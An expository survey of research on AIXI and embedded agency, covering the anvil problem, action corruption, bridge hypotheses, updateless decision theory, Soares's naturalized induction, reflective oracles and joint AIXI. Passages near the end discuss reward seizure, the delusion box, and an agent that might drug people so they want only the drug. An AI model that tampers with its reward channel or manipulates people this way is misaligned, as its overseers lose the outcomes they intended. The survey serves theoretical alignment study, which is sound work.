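V_V, another commenter, argued that AIXI can represent its own replacement. Its hypotheses include worlds where its actions have no effect after a certain moment and a successor program inside the world takes over. In such a world, AIXI could influence the future only by shaping the successor in advance. Mennen granted that these worlds are in the hypothesis space, but saw no reason for AIXI to consider them likely. Before AIXI first modifies itself, it has no observations of what happens after a modification. The successor must also be computable, so it cannot be AIXI, which is uncomputable.

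### When the body does something else

The specialist had a more general answer to worries about tampering. Suppose that from step 718 onwards, whenever AIXI chooses action 1, its body performs action 2. AIXI will believe that it took action 1 and will see the right arm move instead of the left. This is another possible environment, and if the change is computable, AIXI already has a hypothesis that describes it. If the change is uncomputable, no computable agent could understand it either. The same applies to changes in AIXI's sensors.

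This answer assumes that AIXI remembers the action it chose, not the one its body performed. Hutter and Wyeth discovered how much this assumption matters after a long disagreement about the anvil problem. Hutter was also unworried because people have historically believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine, but this did not convince Wyeth. They eventually realised that they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

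AIXI's definition determines what it does in every history that its own choices can produce. However, an engineer could use an electrode to make AIXI's body do something AIXI did not choose, which Wyeth calls action corruption. AIXI would then be in a history that its choices could not have produced, and the definition would not determine what it does next.

In the most direct extension, the agent takes the actual actions as given and plans the best continuation. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking the controller. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game.

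Wyeth's alternative ignores the actions the agent actually took. At each step, the agent uses its remembered percepts to work out what AIXI would have done at each earlier step, then chooses its next action as if it had taken those actions. This requires a fixed way of breaking ties, so that AIXI's choice is always unique, and it multiplies the computing time by roughly the number of steps so far.

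Suppose that AIXI chooses to raise its left arm, but the electrode makes it raise the right, and the camera records the right arm going up. Under the direct extension, AIXI's history contains the action "right" and a picture of the right arm, which match. Under Wyeth's rule, its history contains "left" and the same picture, so AIXI has to drop any program in which "left" always raises the left arm, and it can favour one in which an active electrode reverses the arms.

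Wyeth proves a theorem about the second rule. Let μ be the true environment, and let f give the probability that the body performs each possible action, depending on the action chosen and the history so far. Let μ_f be the environment that receives the chosen action, lets f alter it and passes the result to μ. Then

V(f ∘ π_off, μ) = V(π_AIXI, μ_f)

where V is expected reward, π_off is the agent that recomputes its choices, and f ∘ π_off is that agent with its actions corrupted by f. In words, the corrupted agent does exactly as well in the real world as an uncorrupted AIXI does in a world with the corruption built in. The proof relies on the fact that π_off works out its past choices from percepts alone. Given the same percepts, both agents choose the same action, f alters it in the same way and μ responds in the same way, so every sequence of percepts is equally probable in the two cases.

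Wyeth concludes that the agent deals optimally with computable action corruption. This optimality is again relative to the starting weights, so AIXI may still do badly in μ_f if it gives too little weight to the kind of interference that occurs there.

### Learning from harmless tampering

The theorem suggests a way to teach AIXI about anvils. Before giving it powerful limbs, engineers would let it study the outside world and would tamper with its hardware in ways that did no lasting damage. It would see that its body sometimes failed to carry out its choices, and that these failures followed the same physical laws as everything else. Once a program contains those laws, it needs few extra bits to describe the interference. The leading programs would then predict that crushing the hardware would interfere with AIXI's actions permanently, possibly leaving it with a reward of 0 forever. AIXI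 would avoid the anvil without supposing that its choices depended on its hardware.

Xia proposes something similar in *The Problem with AIXI*, where engineers put a magnet on a fuse and let AIXI notice that its right arm slows down. Bensinger replies that this cannot teach AIXI about tampering that makes it forget the tampering. Wyeth's rule does not solve this problem, because the agent needs an accurate memory of its percepts to recompute its choices.

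The lesson depends on several other conditions. AIXI has to be able to see what its body does, and the machine has to approximate AIXI very well. The engineers have to find tampering that is informative but safe. AIXI also has to expect leaving the anvil alone to be worth more than 0, the value of death.

Wyeth thinks this training would not lead AIXI to conclude that physics determines everything its body does and that its choices make no difference. AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, partly because none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. But when nobody is interfering, the recomputed choices match the body's movements perfectly, so programs in which the choices matter would predict better.

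A commenter objected to Hutter's comparison with people, because people have pain to stop them from damaging their bodies, whatever they believe about souls. Another commenter agreed that humans had not solved the problem without pain. People who cannot feel pain jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until it turns septic. Wyeth thought it sensible to include something like pain in the rewards, but expected that, with the right training, a sufficiently capable agent would protect itself without it.

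Self-improvement remains unresolved. A real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices, and would do so better with more computing power. It might then look back at its earlier, worse actions, treat them as corrupted and conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. Wyeth considers this possible under some methods of approximation but has not been able to prove it, because the approximations might not stabilize. A commenter suggested that the effects of an upgrade are harder to predict than those of damage, because an agent can model a weaker version of itself more easily than one ten times as capable. Wyeth agreed that this may be so. Wyeth and Hutter list self-improvement as an open question even for the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, since that agent also has unlimited computing power.

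## From naturalized induction to embedded agency

Bensinger's remedy was to let the reasoner form hypotheses about how its own thinking fits into the world. AIXI looks for the shortest program that would produce its percepts. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger proposes an agent that looks for the simplest lawful universe in which data like its own would likely arise. Its starting probabilities would favour simple physical worlds linked to its experiences by simple bridge hypotheses.

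### Worlds and bridges

Bensinger illustrates the idea in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees a sequence of cyan, magenta and yellow patches and tries to predict the next one. Cai supposes it is the middle tile of a 3-by-3 grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that its colours come from the four tiles next to it. Under Hypothesis A, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, but the tiles change by complicated laws. Hypothesis B has one simple law, in which neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but it has an extra rule that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen but predict different colours in future.

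Bensinger gives no formula for choosing between them. The simplest candidate would multiply a weight for the world w by a weight for the bridge b:

weight(w, b) = 2^(−l(w)) · 2^(−l(b))

Suppose Hypothesis A needs 12 extra bits of physics and Hypothesis B needs 9 extra bits of bridge. B is then favored 8 to 1. If each bit of bridge counted double, A would be favored 64 to 1. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger names this sensitivity to weighting as one of the risks of separating the two kinds of hypothesis. If an agent penalizes complicated bridges too little, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If it penalizes them too much, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

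A Solomonoff inductor already faces part of this trade-off, since a program that simulates a laboratory and reads percepts off a camera needs bits to specify both the physics and the rule for reading the percepts. Bensinger adds a bridge to the agent's own computations. An AI that examined its transistors under a microscope might learn all their voltages, but it would still need a hypothesis about whether a positive voltage was the 1 or the 0 it found in its memory. Bensinger told a commenter that a complete bridge hypothesis would also specify which physical states go with no experience. An agent with such a hypothesis could expect the anvil to end its thinking as well as its input.

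Xia calls "Let's be more naturalistic" a "bumper sticker, not an algorithm", and points out that nobody has shown that the new prior would do any better. Bensinger concedes that the worry is reasonable and that the proposal is informal. He expects that something better exists because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. This is weak evidence for bridge hypotheses because, as a commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* observed, people got their urge to avoid such dangers from evolution, in which many creatures were exposed to them and only some survived.

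### Does updateless decision theory already solve the problem?

Bensinger himself found bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", and the only framework he knew of that might avoid them was updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed in 2009. An updateless agent uses its original probabilities to choose a policy, a map from possible observations to actions, whereas an ordinary agent revises its beliefs after each observation and then picks the best action.

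Dai asked in a comment on the original post whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time on a problem "that has already been solved". Dai argued that mathematical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, lets us predict that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one, whatever the computer is made of. An agent's decision is also a mathematical fact, about what a certain algorithm outputs for a certain input. The agent can therefore ask what would follow, in each universe it cares about, if its algorithm output X on input Y. Dai thought this approach needed no special hypotheses about experiences.

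Another commenter applied this to the anvil. An updateless agent would predict that the blow would leave less of the world dependent on its decisions, which would be bad for almost any goal. Upgrading to a faster version of itself would leave more of the world dependent on its decisions, so it would have a reason to upgrade. Its goals would concern the universe directly, so it would have no reward channel to seize.

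Yudkowsky replied that the theory might supply one aspect of the bridging laws. He said it left open which prior over universes to use, how an agent should reason with a model much smaller than the world, and how an agent made of parts should modify itself. It also left open how the agent would identify the processes in a universe that carry out the same computation as it does. This last question is very close to the one that bridge hypotheses were meant to answer.

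Dai agreed that the prior was an unsolved problem, but thought that much of the rest might follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. Dai saw no difficulty with sensory data, because a preprocessor could convert it into any digital format and pass it to the algorithm.

Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if the agent added a new sensor. If an agent has a one-bit sensor, its policy is a table with one row for 0 and one for 1. With a second sensor, its inputs become 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the table has no row for any of them. The agent could treat its upgraded self as a successor, but it would need grounds for trusting the successor's reasoning, which is another unsolved problem. Yudkowsky thought it more natural to let an AI treat any event in its memory as an observation, using a bridge hypothesis. A third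 participant had a version of updateless decision theory in which input channels and other events in memory have similar status. It applies Solomonoff's prior to histories of the universe instead of percepts, but it defines only what the best program would maximise and gives no method for finding that program.

They also disagreed about what counts as a solution. Dai considered a problem solved once someone had reduced it to another that needed solving anyway. Bensinger replied that merging two problems is progress only if the result is easier or more illuminating, since anyone could merge all the problems of AI design by calling them parts of the agent's goals. Dai's proposal shows that explicit bridge hypotheses may be unnecessary, but an updateless agent still has to find itself in the world, and Dai did not explain how.

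### Soares's three questions

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, set out what a mathematical statement of naturalized induction would have to contain. Solomonoff's problem specifies a set of possible environments, a way of scoring an agent's predictions in each, and a weight for each environment. An agent A has the total score

SI(A) = Σ[M] 2^(−l(M)) · S(A, M)

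where M ranges over all programs that print digits, and S(A, M) adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that A gave to the digits M actually printed. An agent that lives inside its environment raises a question about each part of this formula.

1. Which environments should the sum cover? Almost no program contains the agent's algorithm, so it would be strange to test the agent on all of them. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to embed an algorithm. The set also has to include the real world, even if present-day physics turns out to be wrong.
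2. How should the agent score in each environment? It might build new sensors, or change its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should earn credit.
3. What weights should the environments have? Simpler ones should count for more, but it may be hard to define simplicity for "possible realities".

Bensinger's prior over worlds and bridges partly answers the third question. It depends on an answer to the first, because a bridge to the agent's own computations requires a world that contains them.

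Soares also describes a situation that Hutter's framework cannot describe, the Heating Up game. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one of them, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking it requires a very long calculation. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0, whatever the agent does next.

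In Hutter's framework, an environment responds only to the agent's actions, so two agents that take the same actions must get the same rewards. In the Heating Up game, however, one agent might find the code by an efficient method and get 10, while another finds the same code by brute force and gets 0. This is a cleaner example than the anvil because the agent is neither killed nor damaged. A Cartesian learner that played many times could still notice that cracking the box always yielded 0, and settle for one prize. But it couldn't consider whether thinking in a way that produced less heat would get it all ten.

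The second problem in Soares's title concerns goals. Suppose we want an agent to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. To score the agent, we would have to find the carbon atoms inside a program that simulates the world, and the program's physics might have no atoms at its lowest level. Commenters had raised much the same difficulty about Mennen's version of AIXI.

### Alexei and Emmy

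In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) brought these questions together with several others. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game with a screen and a controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never needs to think about himself because he isn't in any of them. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

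AIXI is their formal model of Alexei. They feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide this task into four overlapping subproblems.

Embedded world-models, the subproblem closest to Bensinger's post, concerns how an agent can model a larger world that includes the agent itself. Naturalized induction is part of this subproblem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with separate self-knowledge, hypotheses about the universe and a bridging hypothesis, but they doubt that this is the right structure. Each hypothesis would describe the world as if from the outside, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere, and they don't imagine that babies learn this way. They also emphasise a difficulty that Bensinger mostly put aside by granting AIXI unlimited computing power. An agent that cannot work out what a hypothesis predicts cannot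 tell how much an observation should change the hypothesis's probability.

Robust delegation concerns how an agent can create a more capable successor, or become one, without losing its original goals. Bensinger raised part of this problem in his post when he asked whether AIXI would see any point in upgrading itself. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent that wanted to upgrade could trust the result. They also discuss reward seizure, and favour Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal. Dewey's agent uses its reward box as it is now to score the predicted outcome of each plan, rather than seeking high scores from the box, so plans for tampering with the box get a low score. If its goal were to satisfy human wishes, such an agent might still misbehave, for example by giving people a drug that made them want only the drug.

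The decision-theory subproblem came up in the comments on Bensinger's post but not in the post itself. Demski and Garrabrant introduce it with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own program. The agent searches for a proof that taking $5 would bring it more than taking $10. If it finds one, it takes $5; otherwise it takes $10. Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0".

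If P has a proof, the agent will find it and take $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's logic can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5.

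AIXI cannot make this mistake because its formula treats each action as a free choice and computes its consequences without using any fact about which action AIXI will actually take. The boundary Bensinger wanted to remove therefore prevents this error, and a naturalized agent would need another way to avoid it.

Bensinger's post did not discuss subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. An agent that builds houses might create a subsystem to design the stairs, and the subsystem might pursue stairs at the expense of the house.

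### Precursors and influence

Many of the ideas, including the anvil, were originally Yudkowsky's, so the overlap does not show that Bensinger's post inspired the later work. According to a note to the first post in the series, Yudkowsky set out his thoughts on Facebook and Bensinger worked out how to present them.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who had devised the delusion box, also removed the boundary between agent and world before Bensinger wrote. In the most extreme model in their "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" (2012), the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Soares objects that the model requires a probability distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the environment. Demski and Garrabrant note that it evaluates an agent from the viewpoint of a designer outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems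 of embeddedness, but they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

Soares cites Orseau and Ring but not Bensinger, although the LessWrong post announcing his report links to *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. Demski and Garrabrant cite that post for the bridging hypothesis but do not cite "Solomonoff Cartesianism". Their paper has no acknowledgements, and the reading list on MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page also includes only *Building Phenomenological Bridges* from Bensinger's series. They describe their research directions as largely a reorganisation of an agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Bensinger and Demski later announced the revised 2020 version in *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency*. The citations therefore show that Bensinger directly influenced the work on bridge hypotheses. For the case against AIXI, they fit a shared origin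 in discussions at MIRI at least as well as they fit direct influence.

### A formal theory of bridges

Bensinger suggested that naturalized induction might need a new foundation in place of Solomonoff's. Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) attempts to supply one. Each of its hypotheses covers both the results of computations and the states of a physical world. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations that world carries out. An agent can use it to find the inputs on which the world runs the agent's own program, and so locate itself. This directly answers Soares's question about what it means for a world to embed an algorithm.

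The theory's monotonicity principle prevents an agent from preferring that a computation not happen, yet people object to some experiences that minds can have. About a year later, in the comments on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and said that every known solution required accepting something philosophically strange. The theory was still Kosoy's best guess about naturalized induction.

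### Putting AIXI into its own hypotheses

Other researchers kept Solomonoff's prior and changed what its hypotheses describe. One obstacle was that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Giving the environments an oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer, does not help if AIXI then needs a stronger oracle to reason about them. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the need for a stronger oracle by answering questions about machines that use the same oracle.

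Such questions can lead to paradox. For example, a program could ask the oracle which digit the program itself is more likely to print, 0 or 1, and then print the other one. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. A reflective oracle instead answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the program prints each digit half the time and neither is more likely.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles to define a reflective AIXI, whose possible environments can include other agents like itself. This answers Bensinger's complaint that no evidence could convince AIXI that AIXI exists. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program could approximate the agent better and better the longer it ran. But the approach leaves the question of self-improvement open.

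Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's sum M to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and predicts the next percept by

M(history aₜ eₜ) / M(history aₜ)

In AIXI, a program loses weight only by mispredicting percepts, whereas in joint AIXI it also does so by mispredicting the agent's actions. Suppose two programs predict the same percepts, but one simulates the robot's hardware and correctly predicts its last 20 choices between left and right, while the other treats each choice as a coin flip. AIXI would leave the odds between them unchanged, but joint AIXI would multiply the odds in favour of the first by 2²⁰, or about a million.

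Joint AIXI resolves Bensinger's complaint that AIXI exempts its own actions from the laws that explain everything else. It doesn't do the same for AIXI's memory, because it still treats its recorded history as correct.

Joint AIXI can also fail to learn something simple. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that copies each action, giving a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. They prove that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward never settles at 1. AIXI avoids this failure because its prior contains a program that copies the action. The sequence is uncomputable, and the proof assumes an adversary chooses it. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so the theorem doesn't show it would fail in practice.

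Normalization removes the problem for deterministic environments. If the possible next percepts have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, with 0.2 missing, normalization divides each by 0.8 to give 0.25 and 0.75. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized version eventually predicts any computable deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness. Normalization also has a drawback for the anvil problem, because it removes the missing probability, which Martin and colleagues interpreted as the chance of death. A normalized agent is certain that another percept will follow the blow, so it could fear the anvil only if it expected bad percepts afterwards.

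In November 2025, Hutter and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. The paper's agents consider possible universes that contain both themselves and their surroundings, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. The oracles ensure that the true universe is among those the agents consider, even when it contains other agents of the same kind, so the agents' predictions converge on the truth.

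These agents can also learn about themselves from others. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent's program. Describing two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, but describing two copies takes little more than 1,000, since the same description can be used twice. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives more weight to universes whose inhabitants resemble each other. This answers Bensinger's complaint that if two identical AIXIs met, neither could draw conclusions about itself from the other.

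The resemblance affects how the agents act. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But an agent that assigns probability q to its twin making the same choice expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one twin's choice does not cause the other's.

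Reflective AIXI, joint AIXI and these newer agents still maximise the reward they receive, so Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box applies to them too.
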